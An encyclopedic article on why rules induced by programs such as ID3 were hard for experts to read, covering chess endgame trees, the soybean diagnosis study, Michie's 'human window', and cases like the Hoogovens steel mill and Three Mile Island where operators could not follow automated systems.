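# Comprehensibility of induced rules and the demand that learned knowledge stay human-readable

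## What are induced rules, and why did expert systems need readable ones?

An induced rule is one that a computer program produces from examples. The program receives cases, each with a description and a verdict, and returns a general procedure for getting from description to verdict. The rule is comprehensible, or readable, if a person can understand that procedure and apply it correctly to a new case. The method does not guarantee this, and a rule can give the right verdict every time and still make no sense to anybody. In the late 1970s and 1980s, that became a practical worry for Donald Michie, professor of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, and the researchers around him, who held that whatever a machine learns should stay in a form people can read. The demand grew out of one kind of software, the expert system.

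### Programs that had to give reasons

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialist field, such as medical diagnosis or fault-finding in machinery. Shapiro (1983), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, included two requirements in the definition. The program must aim to match or outdo a human expert at some skilled decision, and it must explain its decisions when the user asks. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, called explanation the key clause in the customer's specification. He wrote that software that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms an expert can relate to might have great value, but belongs in another category, such as operations research or automatic control.

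An expert system can explain its advice because of how it works. Its knowledge base holds many if-then rules, and a separate component, the inference engine, applies them. On each cycle, the engine finds the rules whose "if" part matches the facts of the case, selects one and carries out its "then" part, which may add a new fact that makes other rules match. When a user questions the advice, the system can display the sequence of rules that produced it. Explaining a decision this way takes little extra work, but it only works if the user can read the rules.

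Stefik (1982), in *Organization of Expert Systems Tutorial*, pointed out that programs that interpret noisy data may go through long and complicated chains of reasoning, so it helps to show how the evidence supports the result. Shapiro argued that professionals who cannot follow a system's reasoning will not endorse its decisions and will not use it, even if they know it is statistically better than they are, and that those who do use it may overrule it at the wrong moment.

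### Experts who could not state their rules

The usual way to fill a knowledge base was to interview a specialist. A computer scientist, called the "knowledge engineer", drew out the specialist's rules and turned them into code. By Shapiro's account, one working rule per person per day counted as adequate progress. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field at Stanford, had already named this the bottleneck problem in 1977.

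Shapiro argued that experts are bad at explaining how they make decisions because explaining is a different skill from deciding. A chemical company hires a mass spectroscopist to interpret spectra, and explaining how it's done is not part of the job. Experts also learn mostly from experience and have largely forgotten how they learned. Shapiro compared the largest working rule bases built by hand, which held not much more than 2,000 rules, with a chess grandmaster's store of patterns, which one estimate put at about 50,000. He conceded that a pattern is not always equivalent to a rule, but at a rule a day, writing 50,000 rules would take something like two centuries.

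Michie thought the industry could not live with this bottleneck because it was worse for harder skills. The harder the skill, he argued, the larger the share of it that even an expert cannot put into words. He called his laboratory's tests of this "conclusive", though his article gives no figures for them. He based his solution on the observation that masters train apprentices mainly through a well-chosen series of examples, rather than by reciting precepts. A program that could learn from examples could take an expert's decisions as input and write the rules itself.

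### From examples to a tree

ID3 is the central program in most of this history. J. Ross Quinlan wrote the first version in 1978, while visiting Stanford from Sydney, in answer to a programming exercise that Michie had set his graduate class. He built it on work that the psychologist Earl Hunt and his colleagues had published in 1966. ID3 produces a decision tree, a set of nested tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a classification. Each test examines an attribute, a property of the case that somebody has chosen in advance.

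Shapiro's thesis has a toy example about when to use an umbrella. There are three attributes: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the walker is sheltered, and whether the walker is already soaked. Five examples go in. In wet weather, with no shelter and dry clothes, the verdict is "use". Dry weather gets "don't use" and so does blustery weather, whatever the other two attributes may be. The last two examples give "don't use" for a walker under shelter and for one who is soaked through. Between them these five lines cover all twelve combinations of values, and ID3 returns this tree:

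```
weather
    blustery: don't use
    dry:      don't use
    wet:      sheltered
                  yes: don't use
                  no:  soaked
                           yes: don't use
                           no:  use
```

Shapiro then put the tree into English. A walker should leave the umbrella alone if the weather is blustery or dry. If it is wet, the walker should put the umbrella up only if there is no shelter and they are not already soaked. Here, "readable" means only that anyone can remember the rule and try it out.

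To build such a tree, the program picks an attribute, splits the examples by its values, and splits again inside any group that still contains both verdicts. Weather is a good first test because it settles eight of the twelve combinations, while shelter would settle six. Sometimes two examples have the same value for every attribute but different verdicts. Shapiro called this a clash. No tree can resolve it, because either the expert has made a mistake or the attributes leave out something that matters.

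With thousands of examples, Quinlan did not build the tree from all of them together. ID3 goes round a loop:

1. Take a random sample of the examples as the working set.
2. Build a tree that classifies the working set correctly.
3. Run the tree on the examples outside the working set and mark the exceptions, the cases it gets wrong.
4. If there are none, stop. Otherwise add some of the exceptions to the working set, throw the tree away and go back to step 2.

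Michie remarked that many people are shocked that ID3 throws the tree away, since humans keep their theories and patch them. Starting afresh is more efficient for ID3, and a really hard problem may take 19 or 20 rounds. The finished tree is certain to be right only about the cases the program has checked. It is a compact replacement for the facts if those are all the possible cases, but otherwise it is a conjecture that a new case may refute.

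The loop does not supply the attributes. Michie thought that experts can easily name what is relevant, and that the program will ignore any attributes it does not need. Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, doubted that experts who cannot account for what they know can be trusted to pick a sufficient set of attributes or the right examples. He gave Expert-Ease, a commercial relative of ID3, the coordinates of ten points and whether each lay on the line Y = X. The program divided the plane into blocks of "yes" and "no" that happened to fit the ten points, rather than finding the rule "X equals Y". Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that no rule, induced or handwritten, can exceed the power of the language available for describing the cases. If the program is also given an attribute for whether the two coordinates are equal, it can express the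 simpler rule. (They also declared that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.) The reply is fair, but it means that both the accuracy and the readability of the result depend a good deal on the person who chooses the attributes.

### Why chess endgames

In a chess endgame, people can check whether a rule is right in every possible case, which nobody can do in most fields where an expert system would be useful. The rules of chess define the domain completely, strong players find it hard, and there is a large literature of human advice to compare with. Shapiro compared chess with school algebra, the travelling salesman problem, writing abstracts, analytical chemistry and IQ tests, and only chess met all his criteria for a test bench. The full game is far too complex, but removing pieces makes it manageable.

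With three or four pieces left, a computer can also find the correct value of every legal position by brute force. It starts from positions whose outcome is already settled, such as checkmates, and works backwards. The resulting table, called an endgame database, can supply ID3 with correctly classified examples and can later be used to check the finished tree on every position. However, the table doesn't explain why a position is won. Michie saw induction as a way to compress these large tables into compact rules that would be both descriptive and explanatory. Chakrabarti (2009), in *Simple data mining examples and datasets*, traces a successful line of machine learning research back to this attempt at compression.

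King and pawn against king, with Black to move, has 83,622 legal positions. Many of these look the same when described by attributes instead of exact squares, so Shapiro had only 2,412 distinct descriptions. ID3 needed just 304 of them as examples to induce a tree that was right about every position. For king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion and White to move, 209,718 positions reduced to 3,196 descriptions, of which ID3 needed 175 as examples. Shapiro knew of no human codification of this second ending.

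An endgame is an unusually clean domain for induction, though, because the data contain no noise and the database covers every case. Bloomfield accepted that induction had proved useful in well-chosen domains of this sort, but doubted how well it would work where knowledge has less definite bounds.

### Soybeans, the hopeful case

The best evidence from outside chess concerned diseased soybean plants. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois published a comparison of two ways to get diagnostic rules. One was to write down how plant pathologists said they made a diagnosis. The other was to induce rules from records of plants that had already received one, each record giving 35 attributes such as the time of year, the rainfall and the state of the leaves and stem. The program was Michalski's own, not ID3, and its output was a set of if-then rules. The study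 used 290 records for training and 340 for testing, across 15 diseases. In 1983 Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave these results for 340 cases:

| | Expert-derived rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

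Most of the gap is in the first choice. The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease in a list of about three, but they were much worse at ranking it first. Michie's account used figures from an earlier run, in 1976, on 376 test cases. In that run, the pathologist Barry Jacobsen's rules scored 83 per cent, and 93 per cent after he worked hard to improve them, while the induced rules scored over 99 per cent.

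Plant pathologists had also made the diagnoses in the training records, so both sets of rules drew on expert knowledge. The experts could evidently diagnose better than they could explain how. Bratko and Michie cited this result to answer Bloomfield's doubt about whether inarticulate experts can supply good examples. Still, the induced rules probably benefited somewhat from being tested on the same kind of records they were derived from.

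Another reason for caution is that Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who re-examined the study in 1990 and 1991, could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules, even the simple ones. Her notes, passed on in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992), also report contradictions in the public version of the data, including 144 plants listed as having a normal stem even though they had fallen over. One of the experts' rules, for rhizoctonia root rot, required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. Edwards suspected that her files differed from the originals, so none of this overturns the result. But if errors like the rainfall condition were in the rules that were tested, and not just in the printed versions, then part of the gap comes from bad transcription rather than from experts' inability to state what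 they know.

Michalski and colleagues thought the if-then form of induced rules made the conditions behind a diagnosis easy to comprehend. Shapiro wrote in one place that experts could understand the rules and check them mentally, and in another that their transparency was "reasonable, although not ideal". The second judgement seems more accurate. The induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, one with eight conditions and one with only three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and seeds of normal size. Each condition is easy to understand, but the shorter alternative leaves out the discoloured seeds that give the disease its name.

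Applying the rule also takes arithmetic. The system scores each alternative by the average match of its conditions, combines the two scores *a* and *b* as *a* + *b* − *ab*, and accepts a diagnosis above 0.8. If a plant meets six of the eight conditions in one alternative and two of the three in the other, its scores are 0.75 and 0.67. These combine to 0.92, so the system accepts the diagnosis even though the plant fully satisfies neither alternative. Few growers would do this calculation in their heads for every disease on the list. Chakrabarti gives another example, two induced rules for root rot that look like separate findings. One requires normal leaves and the other requires only that the leaves are not malformed, so a casual reader would miss that the second covers every case of the first.

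Jacobsen's use of the machine's rules is stronger evidence than any of these opinions. According to Michie, he adopted them as reference material in place of his own and was still using them years later. This is one expert's case, reported by an advocate, but an expert does not work from rules he cannot understand. Shapiro limited his praise to problems about as complex as the soybean one. The chess endgames that Quinlan gave to ID3 were harder, and a chess master could not understand one of the resulting trees, although it was fast and accurate.

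## Why could chess experts not follow trees that made no mistakes?

The trees that gave chess players trouble came from the ending of king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan (1983), in *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games*, returned to this ending after a first paper in 1979. ID3 had to classify positions by whether Black, who has the knight and the move, is lost within two ply. A ply is one move by one player, so Black is lost if White can answer any Black move by giving checkmate or taking the knight.

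According to Cendrowska's *PRISM* (1987), Quinlan worked up to this through seven problems, starting with tight limits on where the pieces could stand and then relaxing them. In the third problem, four of the seven attributes are distances, from each king to the knight and to the rook, and each distance can be 1, 2 or 3. The other three are yes-or-no: whether the black king, the knight and the rook stand in line, whether the rook bears on the black king, and whether it bears on the knight. These attributes allow 648 combinations, one of them illegal, which leaves 647 examples. ID3's tree classifies all of them correctly. It has 52 branches, and writing each branch as a separate rule takes 337 conditions in total.

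The method worked as engineering. According to Shapiro, Quinlan's induced descriptions were five times as efficient at run time as the best ones people had written. Michie (1982) compared the trees with two solutions that involve no learning. One is a program that searches exhaustively, working out the play afresh for each position, which takes time but little memory. The other is a table of answers computed in advance. In the case Michie discussed, the positions reduced to 428 distinct combinations of attribute values, so the table needs 428 lines, each with its verdict. A tree stores less than the table and calculates less than the search. Like the tree, the table would not teach anyone much chess, although each line is clear by itself.

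Michie also wrote that chess masters find these patterns straightforward to recognise but that the patterns are "effectively impossible to program". "Impossible" is too strong if Quinlan had human-written programs to beat. It is odd that the masters could see the answer on the board but still could not follow the tree.

### Fifty correct trees for one ending

Shapiro used ID3 in the same way on his ending with a white pawn on a7 against a rook, giving it 36 attributes without dividing the problem into parts. He grew 50 trees by varying the size of the first working set, the number of exceptions added in each round and the random seed. All 50 classified all 209,718 positions correctly. They averaged 95.6 nodes, counting verdicts as well as tests, with a standard deviation of 7.9. For the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, he grew 128 trees from 32 attributes, also without error.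 The slowest of these took more than twice as long per position as the fastest.

The attributes did not make the trees hard to follow. Many are questions a player might ask, such as whether White can safely capture the rook, whether the white king is in check, or whether the black king is in the way. Someone who knows the game can answer each of these for a given position. Shapiro had the attributes from earlier work with other people on the same ending, and he did not know how else he would have found an adequate set.

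The difficulty must then lie in the order of the questions in the tree. The 50 trees show that many orderings work equally well, so a player who memorised one tree would learn little about chess from its ordering. Bloomfield saw something similar in Expert-Ease, where adding a single example could produce a tree that looked substantially different and tested attributes absent from the old one.

### Where the difficulty came from

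ID3 picks its tests to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible on average. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits when the possible verdicts occur among the examples in proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Entropy is zero when all the examples have the same verdict. For each attribute, ID3 calculates the average entropy of the groups that a split would produce, and it chooses the attribute with the lowest average.

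Cendrowska shows what this can do with a simplified optician's problem, in which a patient should get hard contact lenses, soft ones or none. Of 24 possible kinds of patient, 4 should get hard lenses, 5 soft and 15 none, which comes to 1.33 bits. These are the averages that remain after a split:

| Attribute | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.29 |
| Spectacle prescription | 1.29 |
| Astigmatism | 0.95 |
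| Tear production | 0.78 |

Tear production therefore goes at the top of the tree, although only one of its two values reduces uncertainty. Patients with reduced tear production never get lenses, so the entropy of that group drops to zero. The entropy of the other group rises to 1.56 bits, higher than before the split. An optician can turn away an older, long-sighted patient with astigmatism in about 30 seconds, at no charge, but the tree requires a tear test first, which takes time and costs a fee.

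Chess players also have reasons to look at some things before others, and the arithmetic does not take them into account. Before he grew the 50 trees, Shapiro had built a more readable solution for the a7 ending. Even that solution classified two positions as "not won" without using the fact that White was already checkmated. It relied on the white king standing on a8 in one, and on the white king being in check in the other. Both classifications are correct, but a player would have given the checkmate as the reason.

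Shapiro thought ID3's rule was incomprehensible partly because its examples were arbitrary. An expert usually supplies an example to illustrate something, but ID3 picked its examples statistically, and few of them meant anything to an expert. This is the weakest of the explanations, since someone who reads the tree never sees the examples. Shapiro did try giving ID3 better ones. He took the 61 examples that had been enough for his structured solution, in which ID3 learned a separate rule for each part of the problem, and had ID3 grow 66 trees from them without the structure. On average these trees were right about only 72.1 per cent of positions, when answering "won" every time would score 62 per cent. Shapiro still expected trees grown from an expert's examples to be more readable than trees grown from a database, and he recommended testing this.

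Repetition is a better explanation, because it follows from what a tree is. Suppose a program should accept a case if *a* and *b* are both true, or if *c* and *d* are both true. That is two short rules. A tree has to start with a single test, though, and no attribute appears in both rules. The best it can do is this:

```
a
    yes: b
             yes: accept
             no:  c
                      yes: d
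                               yes: accept
                               no:  reject
                      no:  reject
    no:  c
             yes: d
                      yes: accept
                      no:  reject
             no:  reject
```

The tree has six tests for four attributes. The tests of *c* and *d* appear twice because a case can fail the first rule at either *a* or *b*, and the tree has to continue from both places. With a third pair, *e* and *f*, and the pairs tested in order, the tree needs 14 tests, two for the first pair and six in each of two copies of the tree for the other pairs. Each further pair doubles the total and adds two. For ten pairs, the rules take ten lines and the tree needs 2,046 tests.

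Cendrowska used this kind of case to explain what is wrong with trees. In her example each attribute has three values, so the *c*-and-*d* part appears four times. She pointed out that the copies also add irrelevant conditions to the explanations. When the tree accepts a case because of *c* and *d*, the branch also includes a condition on *a*. Someone could find and merge the matching parts, but the number of comparisons grows so quickly that she thought this feasible only for small trees.

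The same thing happens in her drawing of ID3's tree for Quinlan's third problem. The tree tests both distances to the rook before the distances to the knight. If the black king is too far away to take the rook, the white king's distance from the rook makes no difference, but the tree tests it anyway. As a result, the same seven-branch piece about the knight appears six times and makes up 42 of the tree's 52 branches.

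Cendrowska's remedy was to replace the tree with a set of separate if-then rules. Her program, PRISM, takes one verdict at a time and keeps adding the attribute value that makes that verdict most probable, until no other verdict remains. For the third problem she got 15 rules with 48 conditions, down from 337. But rules can be opaque too. In 1977, before ID3 existed, D. Beal of Queen Mary College in London had a table of 48 rules for king and pawn against king. It was correct and exceptionally fast, but Shapiro described it as completely opaque to human inspection.

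Both the tree and PRISM's 15 rules lack the ideas that a player would use. In chess terms, the 15 rules amount to a single rule that Black is lost if the rook bears on the black king and the knight along one line, unless the king can take the rook or protect the knight. The king can take the rook if the black king is next to the rook and the white king is not. It can protect the knight if the black king is within two squares of the knight and the white king is not next to the knight. This rule is correct for all 647 combinations, and most chess players could remember it after one reading.

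However, the seven attributes include neither "can take the rook" nor "can protect the knight", and ID3 cannot invent attributes, so it has to rebuild each idea from distances wherever that idea matters. Bloomfield's example of points on the line Y = X, in the previous section, also lacked an attribute for the idea it needed.

Naming an idea also removes the copies. The pair "*a* and *b*" can become a single test, with its own two-test tree to decide the result. If every pair is handled this way, three pairs need nine tests in total instead of 14, and ten pairs need 30 instead of 2,046.

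In Shapiro's a7 ending, the missing idea was delay. The pawn is one step from becoming a queen, so White wins unless something delays the pawn for long enough. For example, White might promote, only for the rook to check the king along the line it shares with the new queen. The king has to step aside, and the rook takes the queen. Shapiro and the people who helped him sorted positions by the kind of delay involved. The trees grown from all 36 attributes at once contained the tests for detecting these delays, but no single test represented a delay.

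### Did anyone test whether people could read the trees?

Anyone can check the repetition and the arbitrary order by hand, but there is much less evidence on whether experts could follow the trees.

The answer depends partly on what "follow" means. A player with the tree on paper can easily run a position through it. In the third problem, no branch has more than seven tests, and each test is a simple question about the board. That tree would count as comprehensible if people only had to be able to apply a rule correctly to a new case.

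Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, graduate students at the University of Illinois, worked on the a7 ending in 1981, and Shapiro included their project report in his thesis. They wrote that Quinlan's tree had proved "inscrutable even for experts" because it was too large and disorganised to commit readily to memory. That is a defect in anything meant to teach or explain, but people can use something without memorising it, as they do with railway timetables. Two pages later, the students said they preferred structured trees for intelligibility but knew of "no evidence that humans cannot understand more general trees", so they can't have thought the experts' reaction settled the matter.

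They also mentioned that their own method had drawn attention to a subproblem that highly skilled players had overlooked when working with unstructured trees. This comes closer to evidence because it concerns what people missed while using such trees, not just how they felt about them. But it is only a passing remark, and the players may have missed the subproblem for other reasons.

Shapiro graded the readability of rules from his different methods as "poor", "good" or "excellent", and he graded the unstructured trees "poor". He offers arguments for these grades but no scores from readers. He was also grading the rival to his own technique, and he had said at the start of the thesis that he expected ordinary induction to give complete rules that people could not understand or check in their heads. He may still be right, since a tree of 95 nodes in an arbitrary order would be hard to check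 mentally. Cendrowska likewise calls trees potentially "incomprehensible" and supports this by counting branches and conditions, which measures a tree's size but not how well anyone understands it.

An expert's reaction to a rule is an uncertain guide. Bloomfield warned that a rule can look reasonable to experts even if they do not use it, or even if it is not valid. Conversely, a master may reject a tree because it does not resemble the way players talk about the game, but might have learned to use it with an afternoon's practice.

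The trees were much longer and more repetitive than the problems required, and they left out the concepts players think in. This very likely made them hard to learn from, though how hard is unknown. Shapiro was well placed to run a proper test, with 50 faultless trees, a database to mark the answers, and a chess master among his collaborators. Players could have classified fresh positions from memory, studied one of the trees, and then done the same with new positions.

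## What is Michie's "human window", and why did he think leaving it was dangerous?

Michie's "human window" is the range of mixtures of memory and calculation that people can follow. A computer performs any skill with some mixture of the two, but people have a limited supply of both, so a correct program can be impossible to follow if its mixture falls outside the window. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes the window as a narrow band and argues that computers in charge of important things must work inside it, because otherwise their human supervisors will lose control of them. Michie was still writing about the idea years later, when the review column *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991) reported on his new article, "Machine Intelligence and the Human Window".

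### Looking up and working out

Square roots are a simple example of the trade-off between memory and calculation. Squaring a number is easier than finding a root, so a pupil who expects many questions about roots could square every number likely to come up and list the results in order, each with the original number beside it. The pupil could then look up each root instead of calculating it.

A chess program can use the same trick by looking up the right move for each position in an endgame database, which leaves it almost nothing to calculate. A program at the opposite extreme stores little more than the rules of chess and tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, until it finds a line that wins. Michie and Johnston call the first method look-up and the second look-ahead.

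Neither method gives a useful explanation of why a move was chosen, even though both can play perfectly. The table can only show that this move is listed next to this position. Michie and Johnston compare this to Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words, when questioned, only repeat themselves. The look-ahead program can print out every position it examined, but there may be a million or a hundred million of them, too many for anyone to digest.

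### Estimates of what a brain can do

Michie and Johnston list some capacities of the human brain to show how far people are from either extreme. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a chunk is a group of things a person remembers as a unit.

| Capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information through any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can explicitly store by the age of 50 | about 10¹⁰ bits |
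| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Addresses held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a chunk in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Transfer of a chunk's elements to short-term memory | 3 per second |

They put the likely error at around 50 per cent. The lifetime figure is consistent with the first one, since 30 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 50 years comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

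People calculate about as slowly as they take in information. Michie and Johnston concluded that people therefore have to rely on a large stock of knowledge acquired earlier, whereas a fast machine could keep a few principles in memory and derive everything else on demand. In their view, even performers who do enormous sums in their heads succeed by quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic easy, not by being especially good at calculating.

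The two authors do not use these estimates to set limits for the window, such as a maximum number of rules or steps, but a rough calculation is possible. A chess player with three minutes for a move can make 3,240 discriminations. If judging a position takes one discrimination, searching a tree of a million positions would take more than 15 hours. Exhaustive search is therefore well outside the window, even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten.

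The memory limit is less clear-cut. In a table of four million positions with four pieces each, every entry needs 6 bits for the square of each piece and 7 more for the move, or 31 bits in all. The whole table is then about 124 million bits, little more than 1 per cent of the estimated limit on what a person can store in a lifetime. At 30 bits a second, a person who never slept could take it in within 48 days. Obviously nobody could do this, and the storage limit does not show how many unconnected facts a person can actually learn. A better guide is the estimate, which Shapiro used, that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. The table has 80 times as many entries, and unlike the grandmaster's patterns, they are unconnected.

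### Queen against rook at Toronto

Michie's favourite illustration was a real table of this size. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. He had computed the best play for both sides in every position, about four million in all, not counting mirror images. With best play, the side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and chess masters playing that side could normally count on beating any human opponent.

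Thompson invited two International Masters to try: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada. They took the queen, and the program defended with the rook, always choosing the move that delayed defeat longest. Every position they faced was winning, but they could not win, even after many attempts.

The program's moves looked bizarre to them. Players learn that the defender must never separate the king from the rook, since the rook needs the king's protection from the queen. The program separated them repeatedly, because in those positions some narrow line of play let it hold out longer. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind this defence, but Thompson could not explain them, and the only answer available from the program was that the move was in the table. Michie thought they wanted an answer in terms of goals and threats, such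 as that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. He called the missing part a "conceptual interface", a set of concepts shared by the program and the person.

The story mixes up two problems, the strength of the table's defence and its lack of explanation. The masters failed to win because the defence was better than any they had met before, and they might well have failed even if someone had explained it to them. Players regularly beat opponents who explain nothing. The encounter is good evidence that a table can be strong without helping people understand its moves, which Michie needed to show. But it also raises a difficulty for him, because the masters' own concepts were readable and still not good enough to win a won game. For this ending, there might be no rule that is both simple enough for people and good enough to beat the table.

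The published accounts of the encounter are also Michie's own, and they leave out how many games the masters played and how much time they had.

### Four programs for the same ending

Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, use the same chess endgame to make the idea more precise. They start from John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. Searle argued that a computer could likewise give the right answers without understanding. In van Emden and Vellino's simplified version, the man looks up his replies in a library that covers every possible message. They calculate that such a library could never exist for conversation, because it would have more entries than there are particles in the universe. Thompson's table is such a library for a chess endgame.

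They describe four ways to program the ending:

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The best move for each of about four million positions | A single look-up |
| Rules for moves | Tests that pick out the positions where a given move is best | The result of the tests |
| Rules for goals | Tests that pick an intermediate goal for the position | The tests, then a short search for a way to reach the goal |
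| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end |

The rules for goals are closest to how a master thinks. Each goal is a kind of position from which the rest of the game is easier to win. One example would be a position with the enemy king driven to the edge. Once the player reaches it, they pursue the next goal. Michie had worked on this approach himself, with a programming language for giving advice to a chess program.

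Goals greatly reduce the calculation needed because a search tree grows exponentially with its depth. Suppose the side with the queen has 20 legal moves at each turn and the side with the rook has 10. One move by each side then gives 200 possible lines, and five moves by each side give 200⁵, or 320 billion. At 18 discriminations a second, a person would need more than 500 years to look at them all. If there is a suitable goal after each pair of moves, the player needs only five searches of 200 lines each, or 1,000 lines, which takes less than a minute. Real goals are further apart and the player also has to choose the right one, but they reduce the search in the same way.

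Van Emden and Vellino plot every possible program for the ending as a point on a graph, with processor cycles on one axis and bytes of memory on the other. A program can be ignored if another needs less of one resource and no more of the other. The remaining programs form what economists call a Pareto frontier, with full search at one end and the table at the other. The frontier bends towards the origin because the savings diminish from either end. A search program gets much faster if it stores a few results for reuse, a technique Michie had invented, but each further block of memory helps less. Similarly, compressing the table saves a lot of space at first and then less and less.

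Van Emden and Vellino next draw lines through computers of equal price. For a fixed price, a buyer can have a faster processor or a larger memory, and on a logarithmic scale these lines bend the opposite way from the frontier. A very cheap computer can't run any program for the ending. As the price rises, the line moves outwards until it first touches the frontier. Because the two curves bend in opposite directions, they touch near the middle, close to the two rule-based programs. The cheapest computer that can play the ending would therefore use something like concepts, and van Emden and Vellino conclude that concepts save money.

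The argument is quantitative in form, but its graphs are sketches and it contains no measurements of any program or player. Van Emden and Vellino say that it works for this ending only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest computer on sale can hold the whole table. The argument explains why a designer short of money might end up in the middle of the range, but it does not show that people can understand the programs there.

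### How wide is the window?

Van Emden and Vellino define the human window using two further properties. A program is human-intelligible if a person can see why it works, and human-executable if a person can carry it out. Full search is intelligible, because it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but nobody can execute it, because short-term memory gives out after a few moves. The table is executable, because anyone could look up a move in a printed copy, but it isn't intelligible, because it lists moves without reasons. Some programs between these extremes have both properties, and that overlap is the human window.

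This definition is clearer than Michie and Johnston's, but it changes the idea. Michie and Johnston require both memory and calculation to be on a human scale, and four million entries are plainly too many to remember. Van Emden and Vellino let people use a printed copy, so the table's size no longer matters, and it fails because it gives no reasons. Under their definition, the only question left about a 95-node ID3 chess tree is whether it makes sense, since a player can't remember the tree but can easily run a position through it on paper.

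The trees also show that a program can be between the table and the search and still be outside the window. Van Emden and Vellino's example of the chess program Deep Fritz shows this too. A complete table for the full game would have about 10⁵⁰ entries and a complete search would never finish, so any program that plays at grandmaster level has to be somewhere in between. Yet they write that a grandmaster with a decent move in mind would probably not change it just because Deep Fritz displayed a better one. To persuade the grandmaster, the program would have to operate inside the human window and give reasons.

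So there has to be another condition besides the amounts of memory and calculation. Michie and Johnston write that a person must be able to recognise the program's way of representing the problem as a familiar concept. This condition explains the trouble with the trees much better, since the trees lacked the ideas that chess players use. But it has no unit of measurement, and it may also be too strict, because it would rule out new concepts that people could learn.

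The window's edges are vague in other ways. Van Emden and Vellino say that a program with very many subgames would be intelligible but not executable, without saying how many is too many. They also don't report that anyone learned a set of rules for the queen-against-rook ending and then beat Thompson's table. According to them, Michie thought researchers should first find out whether a given task has a human window at all, and only then try to build a program inside it. Neither the book nor the paper establishes whether queen against rook has one.

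### Operators who stood back

The idea matters outside chess because people hand tasks over to computers and keep a human in charge in case something goes wrong. Michie made this argument in a 1983 report to the European Commission, written with Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion who had supplied examples for Shapiro's a7 ending. *The Creative Computer* presented it to general readers in 1984.

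Michie argued that when a system does something strange, its supervisor has to decide whether it is faulty or has found a good solution that people would not have thought of. The supervisor can decide this only by comparing the system's reasons with what they know. If the system can't give reasons the supervisor can follow, the supervisor will sometimes interfere with a system that is working properly and sometimes leave a faulty one alone. Michie and Johnston ask the reader to imagine two supervisors at a factory or an air defence centre who can't tell whether their system has malfunctioned after it does the equivalent of separating its king from its rook in chess.

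Their best real case is a highly automated hot-strip steel mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam, in 1975. Such a mill runs a hot slab of steel through a series of rollers that make it progressively thinner. Each roller has to turn faster than the one before, and if the speeds are wrong the whole line may stop, which is extremely expensive. The managers expected the new equipment to raise output, but output fell.

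The company called in consultants from the British Steel Corporation, who blamed the design of the interface between the machinery and the operators. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs, and they became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the controls unattended. They got into the habit of standing well back until something was obviously going wrong, so they intervened late. Productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

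Van Emden and Vellino tell the story a little differently, drawing on a 1977 *New Scientist* article by Hedley Voysey. The company first tried computer control alone, was dissatisfied with the results, and then put operators in charge with the power to override the computer. At first the operators were tempted to step in when the computer was controlling the line more accurately than they could. They learned to leave it alone, and then failed to step in when they needed to. This version fits Michie's argument even better, because the operators made both possible mistakes, and the first led to the second.

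The case has two limits as evidence. The designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see what they were rolling. This, rather than the obscurity of the programs, may have caused some of the lost output. Also, no program had learned the controls from examples, since the designers had accurate mathematical models of the process. The Hoogovens case therefore shows that opacity in general can reduce output. It is reasonable to think that supervisors would react the same way to an opaque induced rule, but no one tested this at the mill.

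### Reactors, aircraft and missiles

Michie and Johnston open their chapter with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A small valve stuck and shut off the secondary cooling water, and the reactor core began to overheat. In the first few minutes, between 100 and 200 alarms went off. President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that confusion had led to "inappropriate operator action", which turned the incident into a serious accident. The experts who came to help did no better. A reactor inspector later told Congress that he had been unable to follow what was going on and had missed a sign that some hydrogen had exploded.

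Michie and Johnston compare this to the search program that prints out a million positions. The operators did have far too much information, and they made more mistakes because of it. But each alarm had a simple meaning. The trouble was that so many went off together, not that they came from a program with a strange way of reasoning. Readable rules could have produced just as many alarms. If the human window covers this case, it has to limit how much people must take in at once, as well as the form of the knowledge.

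The evidence on air traffic control is thinner. Michie and Johnston cite the Coordinated Science Laboratory at the University of Illinois for the view that American controllers had serious difficulty telling what their computerised system was doing. They also mention frequent near misses and equipment breakdowns, but they don't connect any near miss with a decision that a controller failed to understand. In their clearest example, which is imaginary, a system mysteriously diverts flights from the East Coast to Dallas, and the supervisors have to work out whether there is a good reason.

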